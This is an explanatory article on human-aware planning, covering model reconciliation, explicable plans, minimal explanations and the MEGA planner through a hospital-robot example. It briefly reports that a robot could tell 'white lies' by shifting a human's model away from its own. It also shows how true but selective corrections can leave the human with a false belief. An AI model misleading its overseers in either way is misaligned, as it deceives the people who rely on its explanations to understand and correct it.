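# Jointly optimizing plan cost, explicability and explanation length

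## The robot's model, the human's model and three ways to act on the difference

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that takes a robot, or another agent, from its current situation to a goal, usually at the lowest possible cost. People watching the robot have their own idea of what it can do and what obstacles it faces, so a plan that is best given the robot's information may look wasteful or even impossible to them. Human-aware planning takes the observers' idea of the robot into account when choosing a plan.

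The robot can behave as the observer expects, which may take extra time or energy. It can follow its own plan and explain it, which takes communication and attention. Or it can do some of both, and a family of planning methods calculates how much of each. Their designers assign numbers to the plan's cost, its distance from what the observer would expect (a plan that stays close is *explicable*) and the length of the explanation, and a planner searches for a good combination. Much of this work comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University and former members at IBM Research.

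### Planning problems, plans and costs

The methods start from classical planning, where the planner knows the starting situation completely and every action has one certain result. A model M of a planning problem consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment; all other facts are false. Each action has preconditions, add effects, delete effects and a cost. The robot can carry out an action only if the current state contains all of the action's preconditions. Carrying out the action removes its delete effects from the state and puts in its add effects.

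A plan π is a sequence of actions. It is valid in M if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, write C(π, M) for the cost of π in M, which is the sum of the action costs if π is valid in M and infinity otherwise. This convention puts a plan that an observer thinks impossible on the same scale as one they merely think expensive. Let C_min(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. An optimal plan is a valid plan with that cost, and there may be several.

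A hospital robot has to bring supplies from a storeroom to a ward, and four corridors lead there. Going by East has three preconditions: the robot is in the storeroom, the East corridor is clear, and the East door is unlocked. Its add effect is that the robot is at the ward, its delete effect is that the robot is in the storeroom, and it costs 3. The other corridors have no door, so going by North (cost 6), Middle (cost 5) or South (cost 9) requires only that the robot is in the storeroom and that corridor is clear. The robot has no action for unlocking doors or removing obstacles. Every sensible plan is therefore a single trip down one corridor, so readers can check the results by hand.

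### Two models of one robot

The robot's model, M_R, is the planning problem as the robot knows it. The human's model, M_H, also called the mental model, is what the human believes the robot's planning problem to be. Both models are about the robot. Full human-aware planning must also account for the person's own abilities and plans. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, leave these out and treat the human as "an observer only or a passive consumer of the plan". Most later work on the trade-off keeps this restriction.

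In the hospital, the two models have the same goal, actions and action costs. They differ on the state of the corridors, perhaps because the human last walked through them yesterday and the robot passed by an hour ago.

| Corridor | Cost if usable | In the robot's model (M_R) | In the human's model (M_H) | Possible corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | clear | blocked | n: North is clear |
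| Middle | 5 | blocked | clear | m: Middle is blocked |
| South | 9 | clear | clear | none |
| East | 3 | blocked, door unlocked | clear, door locked | d: the East door is unlocked; b: East is blocked |

The robot's model, M_R, is correct. Only North and South are valid in it, so the robot's best plan is North, at a cost of 6. The human's model, M_H, allows only Middle and South, so the human expects Middle, at a cost of 5. North has infinite cost in M_H, and Middle has infinite cost in M_R. East is valid in neither model, although the human rules it out for the wrong reason. South is the only plan valid in both models, but it costs 9, so neither the robot nor the human would have picked it.

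The layout is similar to, but smaller than, the rescue map in Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), *Expectation-Aware Planning*. In that example, a robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an older map. The commander wrongly thinks that one passage on the robot's route is on fire and that another passage, on the route the commander expects, is clear. The robot could take its own route and correct both beliefs, or it could say nothing and take a third passage, which both know is full of rubble that takes a costly action to clear. Like South in the hospital, the rubble route is optimal in neither model.

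To reason about explanations a planner needs to be able to count differences between models, and for this Chakraborti and colleagues turn each model into a set of features. A feature records one of the following:

- a fact in the initial state ("init-has-f", for a fact f);
- a fact in the goal;
- a precondition of an action;
- an add effect of an action;
- a delete effect of an action;
- the cost of an action.

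They write Γ(M) for the feature set of M. The differences between M_R and M_H are then the features that appear in one of the sets Γ(M_R) and Γ(M_H) but not in the other. In the hospital, the features that are not common to both sets are these:

- only in Γ(M_R): init-has-clear-North, init-has-unlocked-East-door;
- only in Γ(M_H): init-has-clear-Middle, init-has-clear-East.

That makes four differences and four possible corrections, each of which counts as one. Corrections n and d each add a feature that the human's model lacks, while m and b each remove one that it should not have, because "blocked" in this notation is the absence of "clear". Any selection of the four gives a possible state of the human's beliefs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 models, from M_H with no corrections to M_H with all four, which is M_R.

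An explanation E is a set of such corrections, its length |E| is the number of corrections in it, and M_H + E is the human's model afterwards. The robot can add a feature only if M_R has it and remove one only if M_R lacks it, so "true" means true as far as the robot knows. The same mathematics would work without this restriction, and Kambhampati (2019), in *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration*, points out that a robot could tell white lies by moving the human's model towards one other than its own.

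All four hospital corrections concern the initial state, but corrections to actions work in the same way. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a real wheeled robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who does not know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, and thinks that tucking the arm is wasted effort. One correction, that moving has the precondition "hand tucked", is enough to make the plan optimal in that person's model. If differences are counted literally, a wrong belief about an action's cost counts as two, one for the wrong figure and one for the missing correct figure.

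### Comply, explain, or do some of both

The most obvious response to a difference between the models is for the robot to comply with the human's expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, the published version of the 2017 preprint, define an explicable plan π by two conditions:

- π is valid in M_R;
- C(π, M_H) ≈ C_min(M_H).

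The robot must be able to execute the plan, and the human must not be able to think of one with a much lower cost. Middle satisfies the cost condition, but the robot cannot execute it. North is executable but has infinite cost in the human's model. South remains, with a cost of 9 against an expected 5. The definition does not specify whether 9 is "approximately" 5, but no executable plan in this hospital comes closer. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues give a weaker definition, which they call the most basic version of the problem. It requires only the lowest-cost plan that is valid in both models. South meets this definition, so the human would accept that the robot can go by South but would still wonder why it did not go by Middle.

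Explicability measures how well the plan fits the human's picture of the robot, not how much the human likes the plan. The human in the example need not care which corridor the robot takes, and a pleasant surprise would lower explicability as much as an unpleasant one. Explicability also differs from legibility, which in planning research means that behaviour reveals the robot's goal (or, more generally, its model), and from predictability, which means that the first few actions reveal the rest. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats the three as separate measures and shows that a plan can be explicable without being predictable, or predictable without being explicable.

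Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the idea of an explicable plan in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, a 2015 preprint that appeared at a robotics conference in 2017. In their example, a robot has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may well have the lowest cost for a robot that cannot easily move around. They proposed that the robot minimize the cost of its plan plus a weighted distance between that plan and the one the human anticipates. Nobody can look up what the human anticipates, so they did not try to write down M_H. They supposed instead that people make sense of a plan by attaching each action to some task, such as collecting or storing a sample, and they trained a statistical model on human labels to predict which actions people could attach to a task. In their evaluation,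 a plan's explicability was the share of its actions that received a label. For example, when a rover drives to a square and straight back, the return trip gets no label.

*Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, a 2016 follow-up by Kulkarni and colleagues, measured the distance to a set of expected plans more directly, by combining three measures of how far two plans differ. According to the textbook, these compare which actions the plans contain, how one action sets up the next, and which states the robot passes through. The cost-based definition above is simpler than either of these approaches. It comes from the 2017 paper on model reconciliation, where Chakraborti and colleagues argue that if a plan is the best the planner could have found, a human with the same model and reasoning ability will need no further explanation of it.

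That paper is mainly about the other response, in which the robot keeps its plan and corrects the human's model. The authors' complaint was that earlier planners had explained their decisions in terms of their own model, as a kind of soliloquy, which helps an expert who already shares that model and hardly anyone else. Model reconciliation, as they call their alternative, starts from the plan that the robot prefers and looks for corrections that make the human prefer it too. In the 2019 formulation, a plan π and an explanation E must together satisfy:

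- C(π, M_R) = C_min(M_R), so π is optimal for the robot;
- C(π, M_H + E) = C_min(M_H + E), so π is also optimal in the human's model after the corrections.

North is the robot's optimal plan, but with no corrections the human thinks it is impossible. Correction n makes it possible at a cost of 6, but Middle still looks better at 5. Adding m removes Middle. North is then the lowest-cost plan the human can see, because South costs 9 and East is behind a door that the human still believes is locked. The explanation {n, m} is therefore enough to make North optimal in the human's model. Sending all four corrections would also make North optimal, since they turn M_H into M_R. Kambhampati objects to always sending the whole difference because in most realistic tasks it would take the robot a lot of effort to communicate and, more importantly, would be hard for the human to take in. This objection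 motivates the minimally complete explanation (MCE), which is the shortest that makes the plan optimal, and the minimally monotonic explanation (MME), which is the shortest whose effect survives any further true corrections.

The 2017 paper's general definition of an explanation was looser, requiring only that the corrections narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest cost in the human's model. It called an explanation "complete" only if it closed the gap. Correction n alone meets the looser definition because it lowers North's cost from infinity to one unit more than Middle's. A person probably wouldn't be satisfied with an explanation that still leaves another plan looking better, and the later papers on the trade-off mostly aim for complete explanations.

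Complying and explaining both have drawbacks. The plan the human expects may have a very high cost for the robot, perhaps because the human does not know about a safety constraint. There may also be no plan that is valid in both models. The hospital robot, for example, could not comply if South were blocked too and both parties knew it. Explaining is limited by communication constraints and by people's patience. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that can perform complex new manoeuvres after a software update. Showing them all at once might alarm the people around it, and explaining them all at once might be no better. The robot could instead reveal a few of the new abilities and otherwise continue in its old, less efficient way, so that the human can update their model gradually.

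Mixing the two responses drops the requirement that the plan be optimal for the robot. The plan only has to be valid in M_R, but it must still be optimal in M_H + E. In the hospital, the robot can then go by South and give the single correction m, an option that neither pure response offers. The human now believes that Middle is blocked, and still believes that North is blocked and that the East door is locked. The human therefore concludes that South is the only way to the ward, which is false even though everything the robot communicated is true.

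The robot can now choose between three courses of action:

- South with no explanation. The deviation cost, meaning the extra cost over the robot's cheapest plan, is 9 − 6 = 3. The human sees a plan that costs 4 more than the one they expected.
- North with {n, m}. The deviation cost is 0, the explanation has length 2, and no surprise remains.
- South with {m}. The deviation cost is 3, the explanation has length 1, and no surprise remains.

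South with {m} needs one fewer correction than North with {n, m} but adds 3 units of travel. That may be worthwhile for a robot with a poor radio link and plenty of battery, but it probably isn't for most hospital robots. Someone has to decide how many corrections a unit of deviation cost is worth, and that exchange rate is the trade-off weight α in the combined objective of Chakraborti and colleagues.

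### Shared assumptions

Everything above assumes that the robot knows M_H. The 2017 reconciliation paper acknowledges that the human's model is not directly available and would have to be learned. To focus on generating explanations, it then assumes that the robot has this model, in the same formal language as its own. The formal model represents only the content of what a person believes, and the paper's authors do not claim that people carry lists of preconditions in their heads. As they wrote in 2019, "an agent can only plan and explain with what it knows."

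How demanding this assumption is depends on the setting. Sreedharan and colleagues think it reasonable in homes and on factory floors, where there are clear norms for how to do a task, and in search and rescue, where both parties start from the same map and the robot can work out what the human has not yet heard. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects it as unrealistic for robots that assist people in daily life, because users can't be expected to spell out their entire mental model. Its proposed system uses a language model to predict the relevant differences from the user's question and the robot's own knowledge. This avoids the need for an explicit M_H, but without one a planner can't check, before acting, that a given correction will be enough.

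The methods also assume that the human can find the cheapest plan in M_H and accepts a plan exactly when no cheaper one exists there. This is harmless with four corridors, but in a large building a person may miss a cheaper route that their own beliefs allow, or may distrust a plan even though those beliefs allow no cheaper one. After testing their planner with people, Chakraborti and colleagues write that humans "are not (cost) optimal planners". The textbook acknowledges this too, but adds that the explanations have still proved useful in many studies and that other measures of what people expect could replace optimality without much change to the algorithms.

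Chakraborti and colleagues measure the cost of an explanation by its length, which is the number of corrections it contains. This number stands in for at least two things, the effort of transmitting the corrections and the effort of understanding them. By default every correction has equal weight, so "the East door is unlocked" counts the same as "North is clear", and in another domain either would count the same as an unfamiliar fact about how the robot's arm works. The 2017 paper also allows each correction to have its own cost, and the search for the lowest-cost explanation then works the same way.

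## Explaining a plan already chosen: shortest explanations and lasting ones

Suppose the hospital robot has chosen North, its best plan, and only has to decide what to tell the human. Of the 16 possible sets of corrections, only three make North the lowest-cost plan in the human's view: {n, m}, {n, m, b} and the full list {n, m, d, b}. All three contain n and m because North cannot look best without both. An explanation that contains d also needs b, because a human who thinks the East corridor is clear and its door unlocked will expect the robot to go that way at a cost of 3.

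Chakraborti and colleagues showed in 2017 how a planner can find such sets by search. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati restated the method in a 2021 journal article, *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, and added extensions and tests with people.

### Four requirements and four kinds of explanation

Both papers evaluate an explanation E of a plan π against four requirements. Δ denotes the set of all corrections, so M_H + Δ = M_R.

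- **Completeness.** The plan is optimal in M_H + E.
- **Conciseness.** The explanation is short enough for the human to take in, with |E| as the measure.
- **Monotonicity.** The plan stays optimal whatever else the human learns: C(π, M_H + E′) = C_min(M_H + E′) for every E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ Δ.
- **Computability.** The planner can find the explanation without too much computation.

A monotonic explanation is always complete, because E itself is one of the sets E′. Completeness alone does not guarantee that an explanation will still hold when the human learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this problem to medicine, where doctors give patients less detail than they give colleagues but often have to make sure that new information does not conflict with what they said earlier in the treatment.

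These requirements conflict, and the paper defines four kinds of explanation that balance them differently. The *model patch explanation* (MPE) is Δ, the full list of differences. The *plan patch explanation* (PPE) contains only the differences that concern actions in the plan. The *minimally complete explanation* (MCE) is the shortest complete E, and the *minimally monotonic explanation* (MME) is the shortest monotonic E.

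| Kind | For North | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | {n, m, d, b} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PPE | {n} | no | yes | no | yes |
| MCE | {n, m} | yes | yes | no | ? |
| MME | {n, m, b} | yes | yes | yes | ? |

The question marks are from the original paper, and the run times below show the reason for the uncertainty. For the PPE, n is a difference that concerns the plan, because a clear corridor is a precondition of going by North. A PPE is incomplete in general because the human's reason for preferring another plan may involve an action that the robot's plan does not use, such as going by Middle.

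The MCE, {n, m}, makes North optimal only while the human believes that the East door is locked. If a nurse correctly mentions that the door is open, East appears to be the best route and the robot's choice stops making sense. The MME avoids this by including b. Once the human knows that the East corridor is blocked, the state of its door no longer matters, so the MME can leave out d.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that even when the robot's plan is cheaper than anything the human believes possible, showing that it can be carried out is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose North also had a door, with the same lock as East, and the human did not know the robot carried the key. Telling them about the key would make North seem possible to them, but it would also make East seem possible, which is cheaper and which they wrongly believe to be clear.

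### The Fetch robot

The papers' own illustration is the Fetch robot, whose plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. It also has to crouch before it moves, but it needs no separate action for this, because tucking the arm lowers the torso as well. The human's model lacks three features, which give three possible corrections:

- *arm*: moving requires a tucked arm;
- *crouch*: moving requires the robot to be crouched;
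- *tuck*: tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The MCE is {*arm*}, which gives the human a reason for the tucking. If they later learn *crouch*, the plan looks wrong again. It now seems impossible because they still think tucking affects only the arm, so they expect the robot to tuck and then crouch.

The authors give {*tuck*, *crouch*} as a lasting explanation. The human now believes that the robot must be crouched to move and that tucking its arm achieves this. They may think the ordinary crouching action would work just as well, but if all actions cost the same, crouching would be no better than tucking, so the plan is optimal. Learning *arm* later only strengthens the case for tucking.

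This MME does not contain the MCE, but another MME, {*arm*, *tuck*}, does. In general, there can be several MCEs or several MMEs, often because different corrections can each supply a reason for the same step in the plan. An MCE is never longer than an MME, because every MME is complete and an MCE is the shortest complete explanation. For the Fetch, the PPE is the same as the full list of differences, because all three differences concern moving or tucking, and both actions are in the plan.

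### Searching for a shortest explanation

To find an MCE, Chakraborti and colleagues use model-space search, in which each node is a possible version of the human's model and each step makes one true correction. The procedure is a form of A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths:

1. Put M_H in a queue, with an empty set of corrections.
2. Take out the model with the fewest corrections.
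3. Find the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If π has the same cost, stop and return the corrections.
4. Otherwise, mark the model as visited. For each remaining difference from M_R, make a copy of the model with that difference corrected, and put the copy in the queue unless the search has already visited it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Models leave the queue in order of the number of corrections, so the first success is a shortest explanation.

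In the hospital, the search first tests M_H, where Middle has the lowest cost. It then tests the four models with one correction, and all of them fail. After n or b the human still prefers Middle, after m they prefer South, and after d they prefer East. The search succeeds when it reaches {n, m}, one of the six pairs. This takes 6 to 11 tests, depending on the order of the pairs, and each test requires solving a planning problem optimally.

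To reduce the number of tests, the search at each model first tries corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the human's currently cheapest plan. Suppose that E′ is part of an MCE but is not sufficient alone. Some other plan π′ is then cheaper than π in M_H + E′, but not after the remaining corrections, so at least one of those corrections must change the cost or validity of π or π′. The search can therefore always get from E′ to a complete explanation without trying corrections unrelated to either plan.

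In the hospital example, applying the rule strictly leaves only four tests. From M_H, the search compares the North and Middle plans, so it tries n and m and ignores the two corrections about East. Either choice then leads to {n, m}. The 2017 and 2021 papers call the rule an admissible heuristic, which normally means an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. Their implementation doesn't fit that definition, because it gives irrelevant corrections very large values. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues reword the proposition to claim only that the rule never removes a valid solution.

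Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the costly optimality test with three quicker checks:

- π is valid in the corrected model;
- π is cheaper there than it was in M_H, or the plan that the human originally expected no longer works;
- every action in π produces something that a later action or the goal needs.

If every action has a positive cost, an optimal plan always passes the last check, because removing an action that contributes nothing would leave a valid plan with a lower cost. But a plan can pass all three checks without being optimal. In the hospital, {n} is enough for North to pass, because North becomes valid, its cost falls from infinity to 6, and its single action reaches the goal. The approximate search would therefore stop at {n}, and the human would still wonder why the robot did not go by Middle.

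A more principled way to require less of an explanation is to let the human name the alternative they have in mind, called a *foil* in explanation research. The explanation then only has to show that the robot's plan is better than the foil. Someone who was thinking of South, perhaps out of habit, would need only n. The textbook notes that this can take several rounds, since the human may then name another foil.

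Testing for completeness is sometimes impossible, even in principle. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change, for which optimal planning is undecidable, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

### Searching for an explanation that lasts

An MME is harder to recognize than an MCE because the plan has to be optimal in many models at once. Testing {n, m} alone doesn't show that also correcting d would make π suboptimal. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore start their search at M_R, where the human has no errors and π is certainly optimal, and put the errors back one at a time. They look for the largest set of errors L that the robot can leave uncorrected while π stays optimal whichever of them the human later corrects. This means every subset of L must also pass the optimality test. The MME is everything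 outside L, or Δ \ L.

1. Put M_R in a queue, with no errors left uncorrected.
2. Take out the model with the fewest errors and test whether π is optimal in it.
3. If π is not optimal, add this set of errors to a list of failures.
4. If π is optimal and no listed failure is contained in the set, record the set if it is the largest so far. Put in the queue the models that have one more error.
5. When the queue is empty, return the corrections for all errors outside the largest recorded set.

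In the hospital, leaving out n makes North look impossible, and leaving out m makes Middle look cheaper. Leaving out b alone makes East look best, since the human knows the door is unlocked but not that the corridor is blocked. Leaving out d does no harm. Every larger set of omissions includes at least one of these three failures, so {d} is the largest set that is safe to leave out, and the MME is {n, m, b}.

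The search needs the list of failures for correctness as well as speed. If the robot leaves out both d and b, North is optimal because the human's two errors about East, thinking the corridor is clear and the door is locked, cancel out. The resulting explanation is the MCE again, but the search rejects it as an MME because leaving out b alone has already failed.

The method relies on π being optimal in M_R, and a plan that is not, such as South, may have no MME at all.

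### Benchmark results

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages) and Rover (planetary exploration). They made the human's models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's, ten in BlocksWorld and Rover and five in Logistics. They used four problems per domain. The journal version reports the same figures. The times below are in seconds on a 12-core machine, and the MCE times include the selection rule.

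| Domain | Full list | PPE length | MCE length | MCE time | MME length | MME time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 12–127 | 3–5 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 4–5 | 9–14 |

How much shorter a minimal explanation is than the full list of differences depends heavily on the domain. In Rover, one or two corrections were enough in place of ten, whereas in Logistics nearly every difference had to be corrected. The PPE did badly in both because it contained nearly the whole list and still was not guaranteed to be complete. The paper's rule of thumb is that an MCE is shorter than an MME, which is much shorter than the full list. Its figures support this only in BlocksWorld. In all eight Rover and Logistics problems, the MCE and the MME had the same length, so a lasting explanation needed no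 extra corrections.

The two searches are slow in opposite cases. An MCE search must rule out all shorter sets first, so it takes longer when the MCE is longer. In BlocksWorld it took 12 to 19 seconds to find an MCE of length 2, and 73 to 127 seconds for length 3. An MME search must check every combination of the errors it leaves uncorrected, so it takes longest when the MME is short. With ten errors, an MME of length 3 leaves seven uncorrected, which requires checking 2⁷ = 128 models. This fits the reported counts for BlocksWorld, where the search expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32 of the 1,024 possible models for MMEs of length 3, 4, 5 and 5. It also explains why the MME search was so slow in Rover, where it left eight or nine errors, and faster than the MCE search in Logistics, where it left at most one.

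The selection rule cut the MCE time in BlocksWorld by between 29 and 66 per cent but had little effect in the other two domains, probably because it could exclude very few model differences there. The PPE lengths show that almost all of them concerned an action in the robot's plan. The three quick checks helped even less. Where they produced an explanation of the same length as the exact search, they cut the time by less than 15 per cent. They were much faster only in two Logistics problems, where they stopped at three corrections although a complete explanation needed five.

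A separate test varied the number of differences in BlocksWorld. With three differences, the exact MCE search took between 2 and 19 seconds. With ten, it took 48 seconds on the easiest problem and almost two hours on the hardest. Real models may well differ in more than ten ways, and later work has looked for other methods. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), for example, computes the equivalent of an MCE with techniques from logic.

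### When the robot is unsure what the human believes

The 2021 article drops the assumption that the robot knows M_H exactly. Suppose the hospital robot does not know whether the human thinks the East door is locked. If they do, {n, m} is enough. If they already know it is unlocked, they also need b. The robot can give {n, m, b}, which works in both cases and which Sreedharan and colleagues call a *conformant explanation*. Here it is the same as the MME, because both have to work if the human knows the door is unlocked, which they may know already (the conformant case) or learn later (the MME case).

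With k uncertain features there are 2ᵏ possible human models, but the search only has to check two of them. The most permissive model sets every uncertain feature to make the robot's task easier, and the most restrictive sets every one to make it harder. If π is valid in the restrictive model, it is valid in all of them. If it is also optimal in the permissive model, no other plan can have a lower cost in any of them, because every plan that is valid in one of the models is also valid in the permissive one. With 16 possible models this search took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for a separate MCE search in each, but with two models it was no faster.

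A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which the authors think could annoy them and reduce their trust in the robot. The robot could instead ask whether the human knows that the East door is unlocked, and mention b only if they say yes. The article's method for planning such questions took up to half an hour on the 30 test problems. A quicker variant, in which the robot guesses what the human believes and then checks with them, found a first solution in under 30 seconds every time, but didn't guarantee that the solution was short.

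### Brevity or durability

Whether an MME is worth its extra corrections depends on how long the human and the robot will work together. For a single trip by North over a poor radio link, {n, m} is probably enough. If the robot makes many trips, it will have to explain other plans too, and a correction that explains one plan can undermine another. Chakraborti and colleagues made this argument for MMEs in 2018. For example, the hospital robot might be sent to pick something up from just behind the East door, and explaining that errand would reveal that the door is unlocked. A human who had accepted North because of {n, m} would then have reason to doubt that choice.

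The robot could also start with the MCE and repair it when necessary. In the hospital this requires no extra explanation, because the human hears n and m now, and b only if they find out about the door. But the robot has to notice that they have found out, and until it does, the human will think the robot made a mistake. An MME needs no such monitoring, but its guarantee covers only true corrections from the known list Δ. It does not hold if the human picks up a new false belief, if the robot's own model is wrong, or if someone clears the East corridor.

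People do not necessarily aim for brevity when they explain plans. In the same 2018 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues gave 22 students two maps of a building, one showing a robot's route and the other a teammate's partly wrong version. For each of 12 routes, the students had to correct the teammate's map so that the route would look both possible and optimal. Students without further instructions mostly corrected every difference, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced MCEs. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the full lists were fairly short and that nobody was under time pressure, so the first result may not carry over to larger problems. It does suggest that explainers want brevity because of the cost of communicating, and not simply because they think a good explanation is short.

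### Explanations of equal length

The algorithms treat all explanations of the same length as equally good, but *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) found that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions. A planner could reflect this preference by giving corrections to action effects a lower cost. This would make no difference in the hospital, where every correction concerns the initial state.

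An explanation can be easier or harder to follow depending on the order in which the robot presents its corrections. *Reconciling Model Discprepancies in Human Robot Teams*, a summary of work on human-robot teams, reports that an important factor is how much the human's expected plan changes from one correction to the next. The hospital robot's explanation counts as two corrections in either order. If the robot begins with n, the human goes on expecting Middle until m makes them switch to North. If it begins with m, they switch first to South and then to North.

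Not every explanation people give is a correction. Most of the students in the map study agreed that correcting the map was necessary, but they were less sure that it was sufficient, and some added notes comparing the route's cost with that of alternatives. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 participants why one plan was worse than another. In one task, a driver has to deliver goods in a choice of trucks, and only small trucks may cross a certain bridge. "The large truck has to take a longer route" describes the difference between two plans, while the bridge's weight limit is a cause of it, because the difference would disappear without the limit. Participants did explain differences by pointing to such constraints. Krarup and colleagues stress that several constraints may each fully account for a difference, and that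 to choose between them, a planner needs information about which one people would find natural.

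## Choosing plan and explanation together by searching over models

In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot has to photograph a spot inside a collapsed building while a commander outside follows it on a map drawn before the collapse. The route that the commander expects is now blocked, which leaves two ways to get there:

- The robot can clear some rubble out of a corridor and go through. Clearing rubble is costly, but after a single correction, that the expected route is blocked, this is also the best plan on the commander's map.
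- It can go through a passage that opened up when the walls fell. This is the robot's cheapest plan, but it takes three corrections: the expected route is blocked, and two stretches of the new one are clear.

The planner MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati proposed in 2017 and published in revised form in 2019, compares both options while choosing the plan. A planner that first picks the robot's cheapest plan and then looks for an explanation always chooses the second option, which needs three corrections. A planner that looks only for explicable plans can't handle the first option properly, because even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs one correction.

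### The objective and the meaning of α

MEGA considers every pair of a plan π and an explanation E for which π is valid in M_R and optimal in M_H + E. Among these pairs, it chooses one that minimizes

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C_min(M_R)).

The part in brackets is the deviation cost. *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2018), a short summary by the same three authors, calls the result a "balanced solution", and later work uses the term "balanced plans".

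If the trade-off weight α is 2, a unit of deviation cost is worth two corrections, so the robot will give one extra correction to save a unit of cost, but not three. Suppose clearing the rubble in the collapsed building costs k units more than using the new passage. The rubble plan then scores 1 + αk and the robot's cheapest plan scores 3, so the robot clears the rubble if α is below 2/k, which is 0.2 when k is 10.

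Chakraborti and colleagues stress that the objective counts only a plan's extra cost, not its total cost. C_min(M_R) is the same for every plan, so subtracting it doesn't change which pair is chosen, but it does make the scores easier to interpret. A plan that is optimal for the robot has a deviation cost of zero, so its score is just the length of its explanation, a fact the proofs below rely on.

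Because α converts cost into corrections, its value depends on the unit of cost. In the hospital, if someone converts the costs from minutes to hours, α has to become 60 times larger for the robot to behave as before.

The designer has to set α. A robot in a collapsed building or a rover on Mars may have very little bandwidth, which calls for a low α, and the robot can raise it when its connection improves. In the preprint, Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that a robot could learn α from interacting with a particular person. They say the trade-off doesn't account for the human's mental effort, but in the 2019 paper they count that effort as part of explanation length, without changing the formula. If a robot has a fast connection but an overworked commander, the designer therefore has to account for both when setting α.

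π must be optimal in M_H + E, so no surprise remains after the explanation. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as a special case, which they call "perfectly explicable plans". Their general version adds up three weighted costs, for the plan, for communicating the explanation and for any remaining surprise. With that version, the hospital robot could go by South and say nothing if the cost of communication were high enough. MEGA rules this out at any α, because a human who has heard nothing still thinks Middle is better.

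### How the search works

Research on explicable planning had searched through possible plans, and research on explanation had searched through possible models for one fixed plan. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that simply running the two together would not balance them. MEGA searches through models, as the search for a minimally complete explanation (MCE) does, but takes its candidate plans from whichever model it has reached:

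1. Put M_H in a queue, with an empty set of corrections.
2. Take out the model with the fewest corrections.
3. Find all the optimal plans in that model, and pick the one that costs the robot least. The model's score is the number of corrections plus α times that plan's deviation cost.
4. If no earlier model has a lower score, record this model as the best so far.
5. If the plan from step 3 is also optimal in M_R, stop and return the best recorded model's plan and corrections.
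6. Otherwise, put in the queue every new model that makes one more true correction, and go back to step 2.

In step 3, the human has no reason to prefer one optimal plan over another, so the robot can choose the one with the lowest cost in M_R. Plans that the robot cannot carry out have infinite cost in M_R, so they are excluded.

The MCE search stops at the first model in which a given plan is optimal, whereas MEGA stops at the first model in which some plan is optimal for both the robot and the human. If the robot's task has a solution, MEGA stops at M_R at the latest, when the human has heard every correction.

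In the hospital, the search goes like this:

| Corrections | Human's cheapest plan | Its cost for the robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Middle | ∞ | ∞ |
| n | Middle | ∞ | ∞ |
| m | South | 9 | 1 + 3α |
| d | East | ∞ | ∞ |
| b | Middle | ∞ | ∞ |
| n, m | North | 6 | 2 |

The search may check some or all of the other five pairs before it reaches {n, m}. Of these, only {m, b} gives a plan the robot can execute. That plan is South again, with a score of 2 + 3α, which is always worse than South with {m}. At {n, m}, the human's lowest-cost plan is North, which is also the robot's lowest-cost plan, so the search stops.

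The choice is then between South with {m}, which scores 1 + 3α, and North with {n, m}, which scores 2. South has the lower score if α is below 1/3, and North does if α is above 1/3. The threshold is 1/3 because South's plan cost is 3 units higher but its explanation needs one fewer correction. At exactly 1/3 the scores are equal, and the search selects North only because step 4 lets a later model replace an earlier one with the same score.

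The MCE search for North also reached the model in which South is optimal, but rejected it because North is not optimal there.

### Why one search is enough for every α

Chakraborti and colleagues state that MEGA has to search only once per problem, whatever the value of α. This is because α affects only the scores, not the order in which the search examines models or when it stops.

Let k be the number of corrections in the model where the search stops. One of the robot's optimal plans is also optimal for the human in that model, so the deviation cost is zero and the score is k for every α. Any unexamined model has at least k corrections, because the search examines shorter explanations first. Its deviation cost cannot be negative, so its score is also at least k, and it cannot beat the model where the search stopped. The best solution for any α is therefore among the models already examined.

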